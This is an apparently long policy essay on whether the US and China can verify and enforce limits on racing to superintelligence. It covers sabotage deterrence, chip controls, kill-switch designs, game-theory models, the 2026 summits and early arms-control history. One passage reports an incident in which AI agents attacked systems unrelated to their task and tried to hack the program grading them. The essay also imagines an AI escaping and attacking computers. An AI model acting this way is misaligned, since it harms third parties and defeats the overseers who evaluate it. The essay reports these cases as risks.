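Fearon has no answer to an ASI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in that case. He also accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed until the other side adapted, and that period would be dangerous. But his general argument is persuasive, because the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive and can choose among many ways of protecting them.

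But nuclear weapons do not protect everything a state values. They make North Korea quite secure against invasion, even though it has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, and American superiority has not forced it to give them up. Fearon compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if its army is weaker. China would presumably risk more to save its government than to save one data centre, so threats might stop a particular project even if they could never force China to accept permanent inferiority.

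If Fearon is right, a state cannot win by imposing lasting containment on a nuclear rival, and much of the case for racing disappears. The rival can also trust an agreement more easily, because it keeps weapons that make breaking a promise to it dangerous. This helps cooperation but does not support the overlap claim, because the agreement would rely on each side's ability to hurt the other, and a state trying to win the race is trying to take that ability away from its rival.

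### How a state might attack a rival's AI project

States have many ways to attack an AI project without an invasion, including missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers, all of which Mueller lists. Mueller also describes three ways a state can discourage such attacks: make them likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive to the potential attacker.

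Protection is expensive, and an attacker can target any weak point that remains. Threats of retaliation are most convincing against large attacks. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but no threat might deter a government that expected to get away with a small act of sabotage. Mueller therefore recommends getting better at identifying attackers, which has no obvious drawback.

Making peace more attractive matters because a desperate government may attack even when its prospects are poor, as Japan did in 1941. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel similarly desperate. But they might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, then steal what they could and try to make better use of it.

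Mueller also points out that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters a rival and the vulnerability that reassures it. If the United States made its AI projects invulnerable to attack, China would lose one way to punish an American breach. But leaving the projects exposed would reassure China only if it believed it could do enough damage to matter. That would be hard to arrange in the United States, where many private companies own the data centres and the industry has a lot of spare capacity. Mueller thinks rewards work best when the benefits continue only as long as the other side behaves well.

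### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to turn Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, into a stable deterrent. A superpower might begin with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if these failed. They recommend communicating this sequence clearly in advance and building data centres far from cities. Their main red line is a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without human involvement.

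In MIRI's essay on MAIM, David Abecassis judges the proposal by seven conditions for successful deterrence. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line, and the line must be clear and possible to monitor. The state making the threat must be able to carry it out and must seem willing to. The threatened harm must outweigh what the other state hopes to gain, and that state must take both into account.

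Abecassis thinks MAIM's most serious problem is its red line. AI that can do research by itself may be so close to ASI that rivals have no time to respond. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Monitoring would be difficult because even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a model considerably more capable after its main training.

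Hendrycks and his colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to help states demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs the information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid the circularity by threatening things unrelated to dangerous AI, but other governments would have good reason to resist such blackmail. States that agreed to inspections voluntarily would avoid this problem.

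Sabotage may also do too little damage. A developer whose training run was corrupted could restart from an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In two war games, Abecassis saw players repeatedly sabotage each other's AI projects without ever stopping them. A state that expected ASI to bring world domination might be willing to accept a delay.

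Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that under most projections, states would have months or years between automated research and ASI. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. A state determined to build ASI would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence can hold ASI off for some years, until governments have a more reliable system based on verification.

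*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* uses a model to estimate how much time military strikes on computing power could buy. Destroying even 90% of a country's AI chips would gain little time, because developers install so many new ones. If the country's stock was tripling every year and the factories kept delivering, it would have 70% of the chips it had planned to have a year after the attack, and 90% after two years. Strikes on chip factories would cause a delay almost ten times as long, but only if they came early. By the time there was clear evidence of dangerous AI, the target country might already have most of the chips it needed.

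In the model, repeated attacks on new data centres work better than a single attack, but no attack in the last year before ASI delays ASI by more than three years. The victim could nationalise its surviving chips and give most of them to its leading developer. In one scenario this cancels nearly all the effect of the attack, and a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could leave the best American laboratory with more computing power than it would have had without the blockade. China would have to hit more targets than the United States would, and its forces are less able to reach them. These estimates cover only attacks on computing power and its supply, and they assume that algorithms would keep improving rapidly.

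In the model, a state that hopes to contain its rival would have to keep attacking for as long as the rival kept trying. Enforcing an agreement may take less, because a party thinking about cheating has to weigh the gains against losing a few years and a great many expensive chips. That could be enough to deter it if it found complying acceptable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think deterrence could slow progress on the most advanced systems for a while but not stop it permanently. They warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only threat left would be missiles, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable.

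### What chip controls can and cannot enforce

The United States already uses export controls to restrict what a rival can build. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, lists several stages of this policy. Washington expanded its chip controls in 2023. It later introduced and then withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped exports to most countries. It also created a programme that lets approved data-centre operators buy advanced chips if they follow strict rules.

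The rule of 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' sources expected that losing all its foreign computing power would at least double the time between Moonshot's major releases. If they are right, the company would release at most two major models in two years instead of four. That would help the United States keep a lead, but Moonshot would still be building more capable AI.

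China has not agreed to any limit that these controls could enforce, and the controls apply to Chinese companies whether or not those companies are working towards ASI. To enforce an agreement, suppliers would have to sell chips to China as long as it complied and stop if it cheated, because the threat of a cutoff does not deter a country that already cannot buy the chips. Tight controls may help persuade China to negotiate, but they also encourage it to make its own chips, which would weaken any later threat to cut off supplies. The programme for approved operators is a better model, because an operator that breaks the rules can lose its access.

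China would also need to believe that the US would keep supplying chips. The Diffusion Rule lasted only months, and if China accepted limits in return for chips, it would worry that the next president might cut off supplies anyway. It might ask for a large stock in advance, but that would make a later cut-off less painful and so weaken the agreement.

Even a justified cut-off of chip supplies takes time to work, because the chips a country already has keep running. If a violator could finish building ASI in five months with those chips, losing next year's deliveries would not stop it. Chip controls are therefore a better punishment for small or early violations than for a final attempt to build ASI. Other countries would need a faster response to such an attempt, such as disabling the violator's data centres.

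### Giving a rival the off switch

Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, has tried to design an agreement that would work even if no party could dominate the others. Its scenario *AI 2040* describes Plan A, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers", and both countries keep building data centres and using more AI under the plan.

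This also creates a risk. Kokotajlo explains that if the agreement collapsed after computing power had grown ten or a hundred times, the race would resume much faster than if the two countries had never stopped. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team, calls the additional chips "dry tinder".

Plan A proposes ensuring that if the agreement collapsed, the data centres built since it began would be destroyed. Each country could have a kill switch for the other's new sites. Alternatively, the United States could build its new sites in Mongolia, next to China, and China could build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither could expect to defend its sites there, so if the agreement failed, each would destroy its own equipment rather than let the other seize it. Sites further from the rival would be easier to keep, so the two countries might fight over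 them. After the destruction, both would fall back on smaller stocks of chips, set aside in advance to reflect the balance between them before the agreement.

A kill switch lets a state bind itself, which directly addresses the commitment problem. Even if the United States had a hundred times as much computing power as China, China could disable most of it, so China would not have to trust the United States to keep its promises. The United States could do the same to China, and neither would need ASI or a disarming first strike.

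However, the design would not fully restore the old balance. If algorithms became ten times as efficient during the agreement, each stored chip could do as much as ten could have done before it. Plan A would have developers publish their research, so neither side should get far ahead in algorithms, but both could resume the race from a more dangerous starting point.

Kill switches also carry risks. A government could threaten to use them in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan, and a hacker or a false alarm might set them off. The damage could be enormous, because in the scenario only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, and the country depends on AI for most of what it produces. The potential damage gives both governments a strong reason to keep the agreement, but it could also make them reluctant to use a switch even after a serious violation. Canada and Mongolia would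 also have to agree to host a foreign power's most valuable machines and accept that their owner might blow them up.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A assumes the United States will suddenly be able to direct its industry as China does, and that China will become as open to outside auditors as the United States is. A kill switch needs less openness than the rest of the plan, since engineers could test the equipment without learning much about the government that owned it. But each country would still have to find any new data centres that the other had built without a kill switch.

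The Plan A team expects enforcement to be difficult. One member puts the chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years at about 50%, or roughly 7% a year. Another member's median estimate is that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the agreement, or coming close enough to force the other parties to act, at around 20%. If these guesses are roughly right, the parties should worry at least as much about how an agreement would end as about how to catch a cheater.

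A government could also bind its own companies before reaching any international agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that American developers might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they would publish, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Outside auditors with extensive access would check compliance. The AI Futures Project expects this to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from or steal. Washington could start without any power over China, then tighten the limits if China adopted similar ones or relax them if China sped up. Beijing would have some evidence of American restraint but no guarantee that it would last, because Congress could repeal the law at any time.

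### Whether fear of war is enough

Katzke and Futerman expect that an agreement would need little enforcement, partly because a state that secretly broke a ban would risk the same pre-emptive attack as one that raced openly. Fear of war might therefore be enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

The threat of war can help deter cheating even if a government doubts it would be carried out. Suppose again that complying is worth 6 and undetected cheating 100, and that getting caught leads either to war, worth −94, or to a mild response, worth 2. If the government is sure that getting caught would mean war, it will comply as long as inspectors catch 48% of cheaters. Inspectors have to catch 64% if it thinks war is only 50% likely, 87% if it thinks war is 10% likely, and 96% if it sees no chance of war.

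It is hard to judge how doubtful the threat would be. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed ASI. In that case, he gives a 60% chance that China would use sabotage or force to delay the American project by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as its supporters expect. These numbers are personal guesses about a world without a treaty. A clear ban might make China more willing to act, since its leaders could point to a broken promise instead of having to explain why a commercial AI project threatened the nation.

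Fear of war also restrains the government that has to respond to a violation. Its leaders may choose to believe a weak excuse rather than start a war over a suspicious data centre, and a would-be cheater may count on that. The leaders would find it easier to act if they could begin with a smaller step, such as stopping chip deliveries or switching off one site.

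## Why a likely winner would settle and a likely loser would accept

A government that can verify and enforce an agreement may still not want one. Which government is reluctant depends on the terms. Under a ban on ASI, the state that expected to win gives up the most. If the agreement instead lets the leader go ahead and rewards its rival for stopping, the likely winner gets nearly everything it wanted, but the likely loser has to give up its position and may prefer sabotage or even war.

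A likely winner can still have reasons to settle. It may doubt that it will win, expect an attack before it finishes, or fear ASI itself. Racing can also be unpopular at home. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans oppose building data centres, and that local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Researchers have used game theory to work out when such reasons are strong enough for a likely winner to settle.

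### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race between a leader and a follower. In each round, both states decide whether to pay for research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. Every discovery is useful in itself, and any new one might be transformative AI (TAI), the breakthrough that ends the race. The state that gets TAI first benefits from then on, and the other state suffers. Neither state knows how many discoveries it will take to reach TAI.

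The two states can avoid the race through a trade. The follower stops its research, and each time the leader makes a new discovery it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader does not share TAI. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The deal guarantees that the leader will win, gives the follower tested technology without the cost of research, and spares both some accidents. Stafford and Trager compare it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons are offered help with civilian nuclear power.

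In the model, when ordinary discoveries are not worth much, a deal is easier to reach the further behind the follower is, because the follower has less hope of winning. But if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the follower would keep researching however far behind it was, and much depends on who gets TAI, the deal may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In their main example, the follower prefers to race when the gap is one discovery, both states prefer the deal when it is two, and the leader prefers to race when it is three or more. If ordinary discoveries are too valuable, the deal does not work at any gap.

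A much simpler version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the winner gains 20 and the loser loses 80, so coming first instead of second is worth 100. Sharing its discoveries leaves the leader 15 worse off, even after counting the accidents it avoids. The follower gains 30 from the shared technology, savings on research, and avoided accidents. Under the deal, the follower gives up its chance of winning, which removes the leader's risk of losing. If that chance is 20%, it is worth 20 to each of them.

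| Gap | Follower's chance of winning a race | What that chance is worth | Leader (pays 15) | Follower (gains 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35 | accepts | refuses |
| 2 | 20% | 20 | accepts | accepts |
| 3 | 10% | 10 | refuses | accepts |

Lower stakes can make a deal impossible. If the loser lost 20, coming first would be worth 40, and even a 35% chance would be worth only 14. The leader would refuse to give up 15, whatever the gap. Stafford and Trager find the same result in their full model when they make losing less harmful.

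Very high stakes cause a different problem, because the follower would then accept the deal only if it was already nearly beaten. Help with ordinary AI is poor compensation for giving up a chance at a technology as decisive as many people expect ASI to be. If coming first were worth 10,000, because the loser would be at the winner's mercy, the follower would accept only if its chance of winning was below 0.3%, and the leader only if the follower's chance was above 0.15%.

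Stafford and Trager also considered paying the follower in money. The leader would keep its discoveries to itself, so the gap would grow, and eventually the leader might stop paying because the follower was less of a threat. A follower that foresaw this would refuse the deal or break it early. Sharing knowledge can solve this version of the commitment problem, because the follower stays close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats. The leader doesn't always need to be able to monitor the follower, because secret research may not be worthwhile for the follower when TAI is a long way off or accidents are likely.

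Under the deal, the leader still builds TAI and the follower agrees to let it, so the arrangement is closer to containment that the follower accepts than to a ban. The deal depends on the leader having something the follower cannot get elsewhere. If Chinese companies can already learn from American models through distillation, they have less reason to make concessions in exchange for American discoveries.

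The model also raises a problem for the overlap claim. The leader pays partly to avoid losing and partly to avoid accidents the follower's research might cause. A state certain to win would be best able to uphold an agreement, but in this model it would have little reason to offer one unless those accidents would do it serious harm.

### When holding back is in a state's own interest

TAI poses no special danger in Stafford and Trager's model, so a state has no reason to hold back out of fear of what it is building. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put that fear at the centre of their model. Each of two states can either race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make its AI as safe as possible. The best choice depends on four things:

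- how far ahead one state is
- how much better it is to win than to lose
- how bad it would be to lose control of ASI
- how uncertain the states are about whether and when anyone can build it.

The results fall into four "worlds". In **Safe Harmony**, both states pause because they strongly fear a catastrophe. In **Preemption**, both race because each fears its rival winning more than it fears a catastrophe. In **Trust**, each will pause if the other does, which is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. In **Subversion**, the leader pauses but the follower races, hoping to overtake it.

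A simplified calculation shows how a state's position affects its choice. Let winning safely be worth 1, losing safely 0 and a catastrophe −C. Assume the other state is pausing, and that a state which races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chances of winning are invented.

| Position | Chance of winning if it pauses | Chance of winning if it races | Expected value of racing | Pauses if C is above |
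|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 50% | 100% | 0.85 − 0.15C | 2.3 |
| Far ahead | 90% | 100% | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0 |
| Far behind | 10% | 40% | 0.34 − 0.06C | 4 |

A state that is far ahead is always better off being careful, because it will probably win anyway. A state that is far behind needs to be much more afraid before it will stop racing. If C is 3, the leader pauses while the follower races. Two evenly matched states would be in a trust dilemma if C were 3, and both would race if it were only 2.

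Roussel and colleagues likewise find that racing is most stable when the two states are nearly even. A pause becomes easier if winning matters less, or if neither state is sure a sprint would succeed. These results support a slowdown more clearly than a permanent ban, because a state that pauses in the model keeps pursuing ASI, more slowly and with more safety work, and can still win.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for a moratorium currently appear limited, but they think fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters signed by leading AI researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two members of the team belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model depends on what governments believe, and a poll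 of Americans is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders, or even the White House, think.

If the American lead is large, Stafford and Trager's model implies that the leader may become unwilling to share anything, while Roussel and colleagues' model implies that the leader has room to be careful but the follower may not be careful. Neither model can show whether the present gap of seven or eight months is too small, too large or about right, because nobody knows how to convert the gaps in the models into months.

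### Building a bigger lead first

In his 2024 essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner recommended that the United States win first and negotiate afterwards. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits of ASI and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of ASI. Aschenbrenner expected China to negotiate because it would know it had lost. Adler doubts that the United States can count on a large enough lead for this plan.

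Anthropic makes a milder case for a lead in its two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has the long lead Anthropic hopes for, which gives it the leverage to seek Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI more quickly in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap data centres and models to much of the world. Anthropic says it supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but expects them to be most productive when the American lead is large.

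Its best argument is that a close race is bad for safety. Companies feel pressure to release models before testing them adequately, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This fits Roussel and colleagues' finding about parity. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers have weaker safety practices, since only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. A larger lead could therefore make AI development safer even if China signed no agreement, provided that the American companies used the extra time for safety.

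The policy is less convincing as a way to reach an agreement that binds both sides. Anthropic explains why China might make concessions to a United States that was two years ahead, but not why the United States would then accept limits on itself. A president who was confident of winning would face pressure to keep racing until the United States had won. The commitment problem would also be at its worst, and China might decide to sabotage American projects while it still could.

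### Negotiating while the gap is small

Advocates of early talks want the two governments to start before either has such a choice. Ahead of the September summit, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged them to find a way to define the most urgent safety concerns and to share AI research. "Pacing" means slowing AI development enough for safety work to keep up. IFP, which favours a larger American lead, also wants Washington to use the talks with China to draw up joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures.

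Negotiating early deals well with the commitment problem, because neither side can yet dictate terms to the other. It deals less well with the temptation to speed up when the race is close. A follower only a few months behind may believe that one good model would put it ahead, and will want large concessions in return for stopping. The two governments can put off this difficulty by preparing for verification first, since they can develop and test the equipment without deciding who is winning or promising to stop.

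McGuire recommends limited talks combined with maximum pressure. He notes that China has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety, but thinks it is mostly unwilling to make or keep robust commitments. If he is right, early talks might produce only statements. But waiting wouldn't necessarily be better, because joint work on verification would test his claim. A government that refused to let its engineers help design an inspection would be unlikely to accept one later.

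### Threatening to throttle China

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow down if that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. The United States would use its present advantage as leverage to get limits on both countries, rather than build a dominant lead or rely on goodwill.

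In the simplified version of Stafford and Trager's model, the follower refuses a deal at a gap of one, because it would gain 30 and give up a chance worth 35. If racing also meant losing trade worth 10, it would accept. Threatening that loss does not help at a gap of three, where the follower is already willing and the leader refuses. So pressure on China, the follower, can solve only part of the problem, because someone would also have to persuade Washington, the leader, to slow down.

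Chips and computing power are the obvious things to throttle, but the United States is already restricting both without asking for a pacing deal in return. The rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States has "curtailed" remote access. Bessent also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy with a licence, as it tries to build its own. Threatening to stop those sales would therefore give the United States little leverage.

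Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is right, Beijing may come to want American chips more than it does now, and the United States could offer to relax its controls in return for limits on AI development. An offer to remove an existing penalty is easier to believe than a new threat, though a later president could reimpose the controls.

### How the choice looks from China

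All these policies assume that China knows it is behind. But according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the September talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships in July with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. They expected more American controls, which they thought would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

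State media have a reason to sound confident, and Chinese officials may be less confident in private. But if officials believe even part of what state media say, they will not accept terms meant for a likely loser. The follower in Stafford and Trager's model knows exactly how far behind it is. A real government has to guess, and may think it has a 35% chance of winning when its rival thinks the chance is 10%. In the simplified example, both would then refuse a deal, even if the true chance was 20% and the deal would have suited them.

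Some Chinese writing is more optimistic about cooperation. A Fudan University (2026) commentary, published after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, called the long-term prospects for working together on AI "promising". It said the summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. The commentary argues for steady diplomacy between equals and does not suggest that China should first concede the lead.

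History may also make Chinese officials suspicious of arms control. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall describes telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one remark, reported by an American who favours a deal, but it shows why a promise of stability might not appeal to a government that associates the American model of arms control with the Soviet collapse. Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" is also unlikely to reassure such a government, since the Soviet Union collapsed that year.

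A ban that also bound the United States might be more attractive to China, because the state that is behind has more to fear from ASI arriving soon. Xi's repeated calls for human control of AI are consistent with this, but they commit him to little, and he has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres in return.

### Proposals from inside the AI companies

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. The government could build this ability to slow research without deciding to use it. Goldstein and Salib report that by September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development.

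Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

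His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company would admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
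- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei wants to pace AI development rather than stop it, so that there is time to make models safe and for outsiders to confirm that they are safe. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He also wants the United States to keep its lead.

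Those two aims conflict unless China also slows down. If American companies lost a year while Chinese ones continued at the same speed, an eight-month lead would become a four-month deficit. Chinese developers would probably slow down a little because they would have fewer new American models to learn from, and tighter chip controls might slow them further. But a delay of one or two years is longer than the present lead, so democracies could not safely delay that long alone. The plan therefore depends on its third step, or on controls that work much better than they have so far.

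Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects to Amodei's preference for starting with democracies, because a weapon or a runaway AI would threaten people outside the coalition too. It also argues that a system that excludes much of the world will struggle with verification and legitimacy. The objection is strongest if China has no part in writing rules it must later accept. Amodei could reply that American companies must show they can verify their own restraint before anyone asks Beijing to trust it.

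### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. At the Beijing summit in May, they agreed to start government talks on AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. Before Xi arrived in Washington on 24 September, Campbell wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026) that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that there was a chance of narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

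The results were narrow. The White House published them in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. They also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, so in these documents the phrase covers ordinary AI as well as ASI.

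Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A channel could still be useful if, for example, an American AI escaped and attacked Chinese computers, and Beijing had to decide whether the United States was attacking it. But the channel gives neither government a way to check what the other is building.

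American officials quickly ruled out anything more ambitious. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Prescott (2026) warned in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that the summit might be remembered as a fatal blunder in which both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action.

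On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings while the countries continued to compete. Sharing test methods would be a modest start on the technical work that verification needs. However, his speech expressed Washington's hopes and did not commit China to anything.

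Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account includes no statement about AI from Trump. It records an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but does not specify whether the plan will cover AI. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump used the talks to warn that regulation could hamper innovation.

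The most specific commitment was only spoken. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. Xinhua reported Xi's general call for human control but no such military agreement. Neither side has explained how the commitment would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on guardrails but didn't list any.

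Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why it was easy to reach. Both governments can keep humans in charge of their weapons while developing AI as fast as they like. An outsider would also find it very hard to check whether an officer had considered a strike or just approved what an AI recommended.

So far China, which is behind, has asked for more coordination, and the United States, which is ahead, has resisted it. Stafford and Trager's model would predict this if the American lead was already too large for a deal. But Trump's dislike of regulation could explain his reluctance equally well, and Xi has not had to show what he would give up. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to decide what happens to planned tariff cuts and the trade truce.

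## Arms control between rivals, 1921 to 1991

Between 1921 and 1991, rival great powers negotiated over battleships, atomic bombs, nuclear tests, missiles and biological weapons. Some of the talks failed, and others produced treaties that both sides largely kept. One treaty banned a type of weapon that the Soviet Union then went on developing in secret on a huge scale. Four questions help to test the overlap claim against these cases:

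- Could each side verify what the other was doing?
- Did one side know much more than the other?
- Could anyone enforce the terms?
- Was victory within reach, meaning that one side could have defeated or permanently contained the other?

If the overlap claim is right, a state close to winning should also have been able to make an agreement work. A state that could neither check on its rival nor stop it should have had trouble winning or making an agreement work.

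### What a few cases can show

In 1988 the Soviet Union let American inspectors live outside one of its missile factories, which shows that a state can accept inspection this intrusive from a rival. But seven well-known episodes cannot show how often good intelligence leads to an agreement. Governments tend to propose limits they think they can check, so the treaties that exist make verification look easier than it would be for weapons in general.

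Historians also have few documents from the Soviet side, so they struggle to judge whether a negotiation succeeded (Maurer 2018, *The Purposes of Arms Control*). Many American intelligence files are still secret.

AI may also be too different from earlier weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to apply the old method of counting and capping weapons to AI. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories and skilled people. Inspectors could count some of those inputs, but the number of chips in a country is a much poorer guide to its AI than the number of silos is to its missiles.

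*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that people can learn from this history how to design verification, but not whether states will want it. Some Cold War treaties worked partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. An AI race that might end in a lasting monopoly gives states no such reason for restraint.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, Baker (2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with the right preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying limits on large-scale AI development would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. One such preparation is to set up an incomplete verification system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

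### The Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building expensive new battleships. On 12 November 1921 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop building capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, and scrap many of those they had. For every ten tons of American capital ships, Britain would have ten and Japan six, though Japan wanted seven.

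A week later, Hughes called this offer "very liberal" in a telegram published as the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. By his experts' count, Japan's existing and partly built ships came closer to five than six. He warned that the three countries would go back to competitive building if Japan insisted on more.

Hughes also knew Japan's negotiating position, because Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, funded jointly by the State Department and the Army, was reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. According to the U.S. Army, Yardley's team deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages within a few months. In one, dated 28 November, Tokyo told its delegates to try for 6.5 and, if necessary, accept six in return for limits on fortifications in the Pacific. Hughes held out for six and got it. The NSA gives the final ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 for the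 United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy.

But codebreaking may not have made the difference. Britain and the United States both insisted on the ratio, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History* suggests that Japan might have accepted it anyway. Even the *New York Times* guessed the lowest figure Japan would take. In December the American ambassador, Warren, got much the same information by talking to Japan's foreign minister, Uchida. *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* reports that Uchida would yield on the ratio as part of a wider settlement that included fortifications.

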